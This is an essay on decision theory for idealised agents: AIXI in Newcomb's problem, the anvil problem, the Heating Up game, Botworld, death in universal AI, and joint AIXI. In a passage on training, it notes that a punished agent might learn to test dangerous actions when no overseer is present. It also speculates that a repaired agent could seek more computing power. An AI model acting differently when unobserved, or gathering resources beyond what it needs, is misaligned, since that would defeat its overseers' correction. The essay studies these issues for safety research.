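A person facing a skilled psychologist can't reason like this, because the psychologist has some access to the person's thinking. The argument's proponent concludes that decision theory matters to us because our thinking is less powerful than A's. This would support the view that decision theories only classify heuristic systems, since the one agent that uses no shortcuts wouldn't need a decision theory.

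### Predicting without simulating

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. A's policy is uncomputable if no single program gives A's action after *every* possible history, and there are infinitely many histories. After any particular history, A's choice between two buttons is one bit, which a very short program can print. A table with a million entries can hold a million of A's choices. A's policy might even be uncomputable only because of how A responds to certain mathematical puzzles in the game. If A takes both boxes whenever it sees them, someone who always predicts "both" will be right about that choice every time.

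The predictor therefore has other methods. She can guess, which makes her right about half the time. She can look at A's record in similar choices, if it has one. She can also deduce the answer from what she knows about A. Suppose she knows that A accepts the argument in steps 1 to 6. Then A will treat the contents of the opaque box as settled, and will take both boxes whether it thinks the box is full or empty, so she leaves the box empty. If she had filled it, A would still have taken both, so "both" is the only prediction that can come true. None of these methods requires simulating A, just as we don't have to multiply 7,316 by 9,284 to know that the result is even. Anyone who finds the argument for taking both boxes convincing has a good reason to predict that A will take both.

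A predictor who does try to simulate A fares no worse. Suppose she runs an approximation of A for a long but limited time, and fills the opaque box only if the approximation has definitely settled on taking one box by then. A can work out everything she will do, but that includes her attempt to work out A's reasoning about her, so her simulation runs out of time before it settles. She leaves the box empty. A foresees this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, the same as an ordinary two-boxer, despite having far more computing power than the predictor.

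The random switch in step 5 doesn't distinguish A from a human player either. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has also filled the boxes and left, so a player who changed her mind at the last moment would not change the contents. The switch shows that the choice has no causal effect on the box. That is enough for a defender of CDT, but defenders of EDT and FDT never claimed that the choice had a causal effect.

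Step 5 requires the contents to be independent of A's input, so the box must be equally likely to be full whichever button A presses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" when an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. By this definition, A's problem is Newcomblike if the predictor relies on A's record or on facts about how A reasons, but not if the predictor tosses a coin. Unlimited computation doesn't guarantee independence, as the deducing predictor shows, and independence doesn't require unlimited computation. Alexei has an ordinary brain, but he can safely take both boxes if he plays a game that left the factory before he was born and the disc fixes what is in each box.

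### When the button reaches the box

Independence can also fail because the game uses A's input to fill the box. A video game can draw a closed box, wait for the player to press a button, and only then put a million dollars or nothing inside, even if the game's story is that the predictor filled the box yesterday. Such a game is easy to program, and its "predictor" is never wrong. Because A's input causes the contents, CDT recommends taking one box, as do the other theories.

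Both kinds of game can show A exactly the same pictures until it chooses, so A has to weigh the programs that might be producing them. By the same calculation as for CDT's hidden causal link, A takes one box if it gives more than a thousandth of its credence to programs that fill the box after reading the button.

A small difference in program length can change A's choice. Suppose A considers only the shortest program that reads the button and the shortest one that doesn't. If the first is nine bits longer, or about one typed character, its share of the weight is 1/513, or about 0.002, and A takes one box. If it is ten bits longer, its share is 1/1,025, just below the threshold, and A takes both.

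When A can play repeatedly, it can find out which kind of game it is in by letting a coin toss decide each choice. If the contents do not depend on the button, the chance that they will match 30 tosses in a row is about one in a billion, so if they do match, A can be nearly certain that the contents depend on the button. A predictor who only reasons about A's motives cannot foresee the tosses, so she will be right about half the time. If A instead takes both boxes every time and always finds the opaque one empty, it cannot tell which kind of game it is in, because both kinds of program predict that result. A's beliefs about the button it never presses can then stay wrong, as AIXI's can.

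Repetition also gives A an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the predictor assumes that A will do what it did in the round before. Taking one box then costs A $1,000 but puts $1,000,000 in the next round's opaque box. A's best plan is to take one box for 99 rounds and both in the last. Leaving aside whatever was in the opaque box in round 1, this earns $99,001,000, while always taking both earns $100,000. From round 2 onwards, the predictor is right 98 times out of 99, or about 99% of the time, even though she can't simulate A. A still chooses only by the effects of its choices, which is why it takes both boxes in the last round, when there are no later predictions to influence.

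### Which sum does A compute?

The formula in the thought experiment can be either EDT's or CDT's, depending on how we read $P(x \mid \text{input})$. It is EDT's if the expression is an ordinary conditional probability, and CDT's if it means $P(x \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{input}))$. Everitt and colleagues compare these two ways of filling in Savage's rule.

Unlimited computation lets A evaluate either sum exactly but doesn't determine which one it should evaluate. Suppose A knows that the predictor has studied it carefully and is right about agents like it 99% of the time. Even if A knows every fact about the game, it must still decide whether this record bears on the probability that the box is full *if A presses the button for one box*. EDT counts the record as a reason to take one box, and CDT does not. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's original arguments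 for taking one box and for taking both, neither of which mentions how much the agent can compute.

FDT makes the choice harder still. An FDT agent in A's position would presumably take one box, because the predictor who deduces A's choice has proved something about A's function, and her proof would fail if the function had a different output. But she proves this without running the function, and nothing else in a computable game computes it either, so the agent might seem free to take both boxes. For FDT to count the connection between the proof and the choice, "computing the same function" has to include proving facts about it.

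The theories do still agree if A knows that the contents are independent of its input, so A doesn't need to choose between them in that case. But this is also true of Alexei and his old disc, so the thought experiment gives little support to the view that decision theories only classify heuristic systems.

### Would AIXI take one box?

A's beliefs about the game are left vague, but AIXI's formula specifies its hypotheses and their weights. People who have tried to calculate AIXI's choice have still come to opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about what its hypotheses are.

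Some of them define a hypothesis as a program that takes no input and prints the whole history, including AIXI's own actions. For one round of Newcomb's problem, the programs that fit the past then fall into five classes, according to what they print next.

| Class | Action | Opaque box | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box | empty | $0 |
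| 4 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 5 | anything else, such as the appearance of a pink elephant | | |

An experienced agent gives class 5 almost no weight. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the weights of the other classes, the expected rewards are

$$E(\text{one}) = \frac{1{,}000{,}000\,p_1}{p_1 + p_3}, \qquad E(\text{both}) = \frac{1{,}000\,p_2 + 1{,}001{,}000\,p_4}{p_2 + p_4}.$$

Suppose AIXI has good evidence that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Then $p_1$ is 99 times $p_3$, and $p_2$ is 99 times $p_4$. The expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so AIXI takes one box. Its prior probability of taking one box doesn't matter, because it cancels in each fraction. AIXI is following EDT here, because supposing that it takes one box removes every program that printed "both boxes", including most of the programs with an empty box.

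Others take a hypothesis to be a program that *receives* AIXI's actions as input. Only three classes of program then matter: those in which the box is full whatever AIXI does, those in which it is empty whatever AIXI does, and those in which its contents depend on AIXI's action.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full (weight $w_F$) | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Empty (weight $w_E$) | 0 | 1,000 |
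| Input decides (weight $w_I$) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

AIXI runs every program with each action, so no program drops out when AIXI supposes that it will take one box. The weights add up to 1, and the difference between the two columns is

$$E(\text{one}) - E(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,w_I - 1{,}000.$$

If $w_I$ is zero, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever probability AIXI assigns to the box being full. If $w_I$ is 0.01, taking only one box is better by $9,000.

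By Hutter's definition, the correct description is the one in which AIXI's hypotheses are programs with input. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and the environment are two machines with two tapes between them. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept. In the formulas, Hutter underlines every symbol that has a probability, and he never underlines an action. He gives the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to an environment program $q$, which responds to actions and does not print them. The other description fits Solomonoff induction, which Hutter's formula builds on, so someone could easily apply it to AIXI by mistake.

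### How much weight do the programs that read the button get?

AIXI will still take one box if $w_I$ is above a thousandth, and the dispute is now about simplicity. Those who expect AIXI to take both boxes argue that the programs in this class are needlessly complicated. AIXI has seen the predictor walk about, talk to players and fill boxes, and it has an ordinary physical explanation for all this. A program that copies AIXI's input into the box has to add a special rule for one player and identify which of AIXI's many inputs to copy.

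The most promising reply is that the rule need not be special. A program could describe the game by constraints rather than step by step, including one that the predictor's forecast matches the player's choice, whether the player is AIXI or anyone else. Watching a thousand other players could then raise the weight AIXI gives such programs, if a detailed model of how the predictor studies people would take many more bits. But the program would still have to account for everything else the predictor does, and 99% accuracy is harder to capture in a constraint than perfect accuracy.

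If AIXI plays a single round and has seen only other people play, I think the case for taking both boxes is somewhat better than it first appears, because a special rule could easily take ten bits to specify.

But the lengths of these programs depend on the universal machine, and nobody has calculated them. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make AIXI follow any computable policy that it expects to yield enough reward, so what AIXI does in Newcomb's problem depends on which machine is specified.

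AIXI's own experience could favor programs that copy their input over programs that ignore it. Suppose AIXI lives in a house and gets a reward in every cycle in which there is at least a dollar there. On some days it wants a million dollars to buy a better door. On others it would rather not have the money around, because it might attract burglars. Its choices therefore vary, and the contents of the box match them each time. A program that ignores the input has to encode these choices in advance, which may take up to one extra bit per round. A program that copies the input needs bits for its rule only once. After a few dozen rounds, the programs that copy the input could easily dominate.

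Another proposal tries to recover EDT's answer within Hutter's definition. It uses programs that assume AIXI will take one box, fill the box accordingly, and stop printing forever if AIXI takes both. AIXI's formula treats a program that stops printing as a world that ends, so taking both boxes in such a world brings no reward. One box becomes the better choice once these programs have a weight of about a thousandth. AIXI would then take one box to avoid the end of the world, not because it understood the predictor. It has also seen nothing that favours these programs over shorter ones without the extra condition, since it has not yet pressed either button.

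### Why AIXI cannot represent a common cause

When the predictor deduces AIXI's choice, she succeeds because AIXI's formula determines both the action and the prediction, which makes it their common cause, or at least their common explanation. None of AIXI's hypotheses has this structure. Each can include a predictor who reasons about AIXI's formula, concludes that AIXI will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. But when AIXI considers taking one box, it runs the same program with a different input. The predictor's reasoning doesn't change and the box stays empty, so AIXI calculates that taking one box would yield nothing. This cuts the link between the action and its causes, as Pearl's $\mathrm{do}(a)$ does.

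One defender of one-boxing objected that this is the wrong way to imagine a different action. He argued that in a deterministic world, if AIXI had acted differently, the world must have been different from the start, and a predictor could have noticed the difference. Hutter's formula allows this only for programs that use the input in that way, and it also requires that a percept depend only on the actions so far, not on later ones. This restriction does no harm when the box is opaque, because AIXI sees the contents only after it chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes a transparent version, in which the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box upon seeing the million. AIXI sees the contents first, so no program can make them depend on the choice it is about to make. It therefore takes both boxes,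 unless it suspects that doing so will reduce its later reward.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) describes the same limit in terms of policies. In Hutter's framework, the environment's response cannot depend on AIXI's policy, or on how sure AIXI was of its decision, once the past and the decision itself are fixed. Newcomb's problem breaks this rule when the predictor reads the agent's policy, as she did with the value-based learners, because the reward for the same action then depends on the policy that produced it.

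For the same reason, AIXI gains nothing from UDT's approach of choosing a whole policy in advance. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also defines AIXI as an agent that compares complete policies by their total reward over all environment programs. Hutter shows that this definition leads to the same actions as the step-by-step formula. The environments respond only to the actions AIXI actually takes, so what it would have done in other circumstances never affects its reward.

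Demski and Garrabrant observe that dualistic models tend to leave out self-reference, because they treat the agent as a different kind of thing from whatever it reasons about. AIXI has this problem partly because its formula is incomputable, so no program on its list can run it. But a computable agent of the same design would have the same problem, because its hypotheses could include an exact copy of its own program filling the boxes, and it would still evaluate each action as if the copy might do something else.

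## What goes wrong when an agent that takes itself to be outside the world runs inside it?

Suppose engineers build a very good approximation of AIXI and run it on a computer next to the coin machine. A cable still carries actions one way and percepts the other, but the agent now has other connections to the room that AIXI's hypotheses leave out. Its computer gives off heat, a visitor could read its memory, and an anvil could fall on it.

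### The anvil problem

In a LessWrong comment in March 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces the difficulty to how AIXI plans. Its formula takes a maximum at every future step, so AIXI wrongly assumes that its policy is fixed and that it will always choose the best action, even after an event that wrecks its hardware.

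Suppose the coin machine has a third button that drops an anvil on AIXI's computer. AIXI has never pressed this button. It has 1,000 steps left and expects 0.8 coins per step from the left button. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the third button pays a coin every time and a 90% chance that it pays nothing.

- Always pressing left is worth 800 coins.
- Trying the new button once, and going back to the left if it doesn't pay, is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 999 × 0.8 = 819.28 coins.

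AIXI presses the new button, the anvil falls, and AIXI collects nothing more. It would have left the button alone if it had assigned a probability above about 2.4% to losing all future coins. AIXI can represent that outcome, since some of its hypotheses are programs that stop paying or stop printing. But it has no hypothesis in which the anvil ends the payments by destroying the computation that chooses the buttons. Since that is our main reason for expecting trouble, AIXI would need a different reason to expect it.

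*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) considers several remedies in a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. One is a scanner that lets AIXI read the state of its own transistors. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but it would still assume that its later actions follow from its formula and an intact memory.

Another approach is to train AIXI by lowering its reward slightly whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger has three objections. AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers recognise as dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar threats. It might still suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the punishment button, which would give it a reason to test the cliff when nobody is there.

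Watching an anvil destroy an identical machine doesn't help AIXI much either. Its own percepts continue, and it has no particular reason to draw conclusions about itself from the other machine, because no program among its hypotheses is AIXI.

A commenter on Bensinger's post proposed a harder case for the critics, in which one AIXI runs on several synchronised machines in different cities. Whenever it loses a machine, it also loses its cameras and arms in that city, and rewards become harder to get. It could learn to protect the remaining machines as it would any useful tool, without understanding that they compute its choices. This seems right, and it shows that AIXI need not be reckless about its hardware. But AIXI would still expect to go on choosing after it lost the last machine.

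Any learner can destroy itself because it lacks information. Another commenter said that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger replied that the key question is whether AIXI would ever learn to avoid such mistakes, as children do when they grow up. He distinguishes mistakes caused by too little data, which more experience can correct, from mistakes caused by a bad prior, and he thinks AIXI's mistakes come partly from a bad prior.

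### The Heating Up game

An agent's hardware can matter even if nothing damages it. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the *Heating Up game*, in which an agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action $P$ takes one prize. Action $X$ cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a scrambled code that takes an enormous calculation to undo. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent.

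| | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1 | 0 |
| $X$ | 10 | 0 |

This game violates the assumption that the amount an agent computes doesn't affect its reward. Suppose two agents both choose $P$, one after a moment's thought and the other after running a million programs. The first gets a prize and the second gets nothing. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only the action $P$, so it cannot treat the two agents differently. Soares concludes that no environment in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence captures this game.

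An agent that runs AIXI's calculation before every action overheats no matter which action it chooses. It may learn to predict that both actions yield no reward, and this prediction will be correct as long as it keeps calculating the same way. But it will never consider calculating less, because that isn't one of its actions.

Soares points out that even scoring an agent in this game is difficult, because we have to decide what it "could have done". Whether a clever agent could work out $X$ without overheating depends on its hardware.

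### A trade in Botworld

*Failures of an embodied AIXI* describes a game in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots carry the computers that control them. The agent is AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. It controls a robot called Rob, which starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, is in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying.

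Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if Rob commits first. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer. They must contain a short program that will obviously drop the cargo on the next step and then do nothing for the rest of that step.

1. Rob moves to the right cell.
2. Rob rewrites its registers, and Omega inspects them.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
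4. Rob picks up the $100 cargo.
5. Rob returns to the left cell.

A small handwritten program can do this, but AIXI*tl* cannot, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that holds its next action. Omega can also see the registers that hold AIXI*tl*'s program, so they affect the reward, but AIXI*tl* cannot choose their contents. The assumption that fails this time is that the agent's code cannot be altered and that only the agent's actions depend on it.

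Omega's game seems fair even though Omega reads the agent's code. Lattimore and Hutter's diagonal environment is aimed at one agent, but Omega will trade with any robot that can put the required program in its registers. An AIXI*tl* outside Botworld could write a program for Rob that wins.

The obvious remedy is to connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its source code, but the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. A commenter on the post replied that it would at least be AIXI*tl* for one step. He expected it to perform very badly, because it starts with no good model of self-modification and would almost certainly replace itself with something useless.

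Even with limited hypotheses, the agent has none that contains it. Suppose $l$ is 20 bits and $t$ is 1,000 steps. The agent runs about a million programs for up to 1,000 steps each, or up to about a billion steps per turn. A program for a world that contains the agent has to carry out all of these steps, so it can't be one of the programs that run for at most 1,000. Soares notes that such an agent assigns probability zero to its own existence.

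### Does believing in separation do any harm?

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem will matter in practice. According to Cole Wyeth, who summarised his view in a comment on Bensinger's post, Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as we see our hands while we write. The model would cover all of the agent's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices. Hutter also points out that people have long believed in immaterial souls and have mostly got along fine.

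Critics reply that people had pain to protect them. People who can't feel pain sometimes jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it becomes infected. On this view, the belief in a soul did little harm because it had little effect on how people treated their bodies. Another comment on Bensinger's post makes a similar point about religious people, who wear helmets where heavy objects might fall on them.

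Engineers could give AIXI something like pain by fitting its casing with sensors that lower its reward when something strikes it. AIXI could learn to avoid these signals without knowing what its body is. Bensinger answers that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving. Where pain gives no warning, we depend on knowing that we can die, and an agent without this knowledge would need human supervision.

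I think the critics are right about the human analogy. The analogy shows that a false belief about the mind is fairly harmless when a creature's behaviour depends mostly on other things. AIXI derives every action from its hypotheses, so it would act on the same mistake far more consistently. But Hutter's conclusion may still hold for an agent whose sensors and training cover most of the dangers it will meet.

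### Missing probability as death

AIXI might also protect itself because it wants its percepts to continue. Because some of its hypotheses stop printing, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After history $h$ and action $a$, a hypothesis $\nu$ gives death the probability

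$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

An agent that receives no percept can't take another action, because its policy chooses actions only in response to percepts. Martin and colleagues treat this as death and prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, it is equivalent to entering a state where every later reward is 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death whenever it has a better option. If all rewards are negative, 0 is the best possible outcome, and the agent will choose certain death as soon as it can.

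This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* has an example that shows why it matters here. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$, and these weights add up to 1. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth

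$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \tfrac23,$$

so the agent chooses the safe action. Now subtract 3 from every reward, so that action 1 brings −2 and action 2 brings −1. The value of the safe policy falls by 3, to −2. The value of the dangerous policy falls by only 1, to −1/3, because an agent that may die early can expect fewer of the reduced rewards. The agent now prefers the dangerous action.

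The result depends on treating the missing probability as death. *Value Under Ignorance* finds no strong argument for this interpretation and considers ignorance an equally natural one. A program that stops printing may be a predictor that has failed, in which case the agent knows nothing about what comes next. A cautious agent could then assume the lowest possible reward from that point on, which in this example is 1 before the subtraction and −2 after it.

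| | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Always action 2, if the missing probability is death | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Always action 2, if it is ignorance | 4/3 | −5/3 |

If the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance, action 2 is better by a third in both columns, so the subtraction no longer affects its choice. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values.

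AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger from experience. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two hypotheses that differ only in its chance of dying at each step, which is 10% under one and zero under the other. If it survives 50 steps, the odds of the dangerous hypothesis against the safe one fall to $0.9^{50}$, or about 1 to 200. This is a correct Bayesian update, since survival is more likely in a safe world. But only the agent's death could count in favour of the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

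Even so, AIXI may keep fearing actions it never takes. If it always stays away from a cliff, it cannot test its fear, just as an agent with a dogmatic prior cannot test its belief in hell. AIXI becomes confident that risks are harmless only by taking them and surviving. Harmless shocks to its computer could therefore make it less careful about the anvil.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way. Nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour is too dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The proposal also requires designers to treat the missing probability as the probability of death when they calculate value, because an agent that treated it as ignorance would see no advantage in shutting itself down.

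### When something alters the agent's actions

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they found that they were using different definitions of AIXI. AIXI's formula determines what it does after any history that its own choices could have produced. The formula doesn't settle what AIXI should do after an action it would not have chosen, which can happen if radiation flips a bit between the agent's choice and the button.

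The simplest extension of AIXI accepts the record of which buttons were actually pressed and plans from there, as if someone else had pressed them. It learns nothing about its own hardware from a wrong press, because its hypotheses treat presses as inputs and don't explain them.

In Wyeth's alternative, the agent ignores the record of its presses. It uses its percepts to recompute what it would have chosen at each step:

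$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with ties broken consistently. The repaired policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, chooses what $\pi$ would choose next if the recomputed actions were the real ones. When an altered press has an unexpected result, the repaired agent must attribute that result to the world.

Suppose the coin machine, with its original two buttons, is in a room where radiation flips 90% of the agent's actions, turning left into right and right into left. The left button pays with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.3, so an agent that chooses left gets a coin with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

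| Agent's choice | No radiation | 50% flipped | 90% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The unrepaired agent sees from its record that left presses pay 80% of the time, so it keeps choosing left. In the last column it earns 0.35 coins per step while still expecting 0.8. The repaired agent compares the coins with its own choices. Once it has tried both often enough, it learns that right is the better choice in this room. If it could also decide where to work, it would give up as much as 0.25 coins per step to avoid a room where half its actions are flipped, whereas the unrepaired agent would see no reason to avoid that room.

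Wyeth proved that the repair works in general. Let $f(a' \mid a)$ be the probability that action $a'$ reaches the environment when the agent has chosen $a$. (In the full version, $f$ can also depend on the history.) Let $\mu$ be the real environment, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that alters each action according to $f$ and then responds as $\mu$ would:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i).$$

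If we write $f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}$ for the repaired policy with its actions altered, and use a superscript for the policy acting in an environment, the theorem is

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\, e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\, e_{1:t}).$$

When its actions are altered, the repaired agent has the same chance of receiving any given sequence of percepts as an ordinary AIXI in a world whose rules include the alteration. The two agents therefore have the same expected reward.

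The room with 90% flips shows why. Suppose the repaired agent chooses left, gets a coin and then chooses right. After it chooses left, the probability of a coin from the left button is 0.08 and from the right button 0.27. The agent's next choice depends on the coin and not on which button moved, so it is the same in both cases. The probability of two coins in a row is therefore (0.08 + 0.27) × 0.75 = 0.2625, the same as in a world where choosing left gives a coin with probability 0.35 and choosing right gives one with probability 0.75. The unrepaired agent's second choice could depend on which button had moved, and then the sum would not factor this way.

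The theorem also holds for other deterministic policies, including one that always chooses left, so it doesn't show that the agent chooses well. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior would be just as dogmatic after the repair. The theorem shows only that altered actions are no harder for the repaired agent than an ordinary world with the same rules would be for AIXI. AIXI can learn those rules if they are computable.

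The argument from the flipped actions to the anvil is less formal. Suppose engineers first interfere with the agent's hardware in harmless ways while it watches its own arm through a camera. It sees the arm press the wrong button whenever they heat a certain chip, and it learns how physical changes to the computer alter its actions. The simplest extension of what it has learned is that an anvil would alter them permanently, so it avoids the anvil. The agent now believes that damage to the computer changes what its choices do, but it still doesn't believe that the computer makes those choices.

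Whenever the hardware is working, a hypothesis that takes AIXI's choices as inputs will predict its percepts better than one that relies on the physics of the computer alone. AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, and no computable hypothesis can predict all of them, but the agent can recompute them exactly. It therefore has reason not to conclude that its choices have no effect, even though the physics of the computer determines what the arm does.

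### What the repair leaves out

The repair doesn't help in the Heating Up game or in Botworld, because nothing alters the agent's actions in either. The thermometer responds to the calculation behind the action, and Omega responds to the agent's code. The repaired agent has no more control over its calculations or its code than AIXI does. It also generates even more heat, because it recomputes its earlier choices at every step.

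It is also unclear whether the repaired agent would seek more computing power. A real machine can only approximate AIXI's choices. If it later gets a faster processor, it may recompute its earlier actions, find that some were poor, and treat them as altered. It might then infer that faster processors prevent alterations and try to get more of them. Wyeth thinks this is possible for some ways of approximating AIXI, but he hasn't been able to prove it, because the approximations may not converge steadily enough.

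Every agent that runs inside its world has limited computation, which makes an upgrade harder to evaluate than damage. The agent can learn what it would lose with half its memory by running a smaller version of itself, but it can't run a version ten times its size to find out what that version would choose, so it can only extrapolate roughly.

The repaired agent also can't treat its own existence as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis describes a universe with a single computer that could run such an agent, and another describes a universe with a million. An embedded agent might take its existence as evidence for the second, although philosophers dispute this kind of reasoning. If both hypotheses predict the same percepts, the repaired agent leaves their relative weights unchanged. It learns about its hardware only when the hardware interferes with the results of its choices. An agent that also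 predicted its own actions could detect a flipped action because its prediction would fail.

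## Can the agent learn by predicting its own actions along with the world?

The most direct way to build an agent that predicts its own actions is to treat them as part of the sequence it predicts, rather than as inputs. Solomonoff induction can predict any sequence of symbols, so we can apply it to the whole history $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as if one program had printed both the actions and the percepts. People who misread AIXI's formula this way expected AIXI to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Wyeth and Hutter adopt this approach deliberately and call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent fails, but Wyeth and Hutter looked for a solid formal proof and found none.

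### How an action changes the weights

Let $M(h)$ be the Solomonoff probability of a history $h$, which now includes the actions. When joint AIXI considers action $a$ after history $h$, it gives a hypothesis $\nu$ with prior weight $w_\nu$ the new weight

$$w_\nu(ha) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{M(ha)} = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,\nu(a \mid h)}{M(ha)}.$$

The factor $\nu(a \mid h)$ is the probability of the action under the hypothesis. It shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the action was more probable. AIXI's weights do not include this factor.

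Suppose the right button of a coin machine pays with probability 0.3, and the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about the left button.

| Hypothesis | Agent presses left | Left button pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stingy | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Generous | 0.1 | 0.8 |

AIXI ignores the middle column. It expects 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 coins from the left button and presses it. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, it raises the probability of the stingy hypothesis to 0.9 and lowers that of the generous one to 0.1. It expects only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 coins, so it presses right. This is EDT's reasoning, because joint AIXI treats its action as evidence about the hypothesis, just as EDT treats an action as evidence about the parasite.

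The two agents differ here because each hypothesis links the agent's habits to the payout. If the agent also considered the other two combinations and gave all four equal weight, pressing left would give no information about the payout, and joint AIXI would expect 0.5 coins too. Wyeth and Hutter show that, in general, if the weights treat the agent and the environment as independent, the joint calculation gives AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. Solomonoff's $M$ includes all the independent combinations, but also includes programs in which one cause produces both the action and the percept.

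The extra factor affects learning as well as choice. Suppose one hypothesis gives each percept that occurs a probability of 0.8 and each of the agent's presses 0.5, while another gives each percept 0.6 and each press 0.9. Each step multiplies the first hypothesis's weight by 0.4 and the second's by 0.54, so after ten steps the second has gained on the first by a factor of about 20, even though it is worse at predicting the coins. AIXI would have favoured the first by a factor of about 18. Joint AIXI recovers if a third hypothesis predicts both well, since each step would multiply that hypothesis's weight by 0.72. But there may be no such hypothesis, because the presses come from the agent's own calculation.

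### EDT and CDT over many steps

Joint AIXI plans many steps ahead, whereas EDT and CDT as philosophers usually state them cover a single choice. Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent that lives for $m$ steps. The agent has a model $\mu$ of the hidden state, its own actions and its percepts. The value of policy $\pi$ after history $h$ and action $a_t$ is

$$V(ha_t) = \sum_{e_t} P(e_t)\,\big[u(e_t) + V(ha_te_ta_{t+1})\big],$$

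where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses next. The theories differ only in the probability they use for the next percept.

| Theory | $P(e_t)$ |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e_t \mid h a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e_t \mid h a_t, \pi_{t+1:m})$ |
| Causal | $\mu(e_t \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a_t))$ |

All three treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state. An action-evidential agent also updates on the action it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent updates on everything it would do for the rest of its life ($\pi_{t+1:m}$), including in situations that may never arise.

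CDT has only one sequential form. An intervention on a later action carries no information about the hidden state and can't affect an earlier percept. Intervening on the whole policy therefore gives the next percept the same probability as intervening on only the next action.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two evidential forms with a longer version of the kitten problem, using the same odds and payoffs as before. The parasite reduces the agent's payoff by 10, but the agent can first see a doctor, who removes it for a fee of 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy. If it is infected, it meets a kitten with probability 1/5 and otherwise falls ill at once.

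Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, so each compares the doctor's fee with the risk of skipping the doctor and then not petting the kitten.

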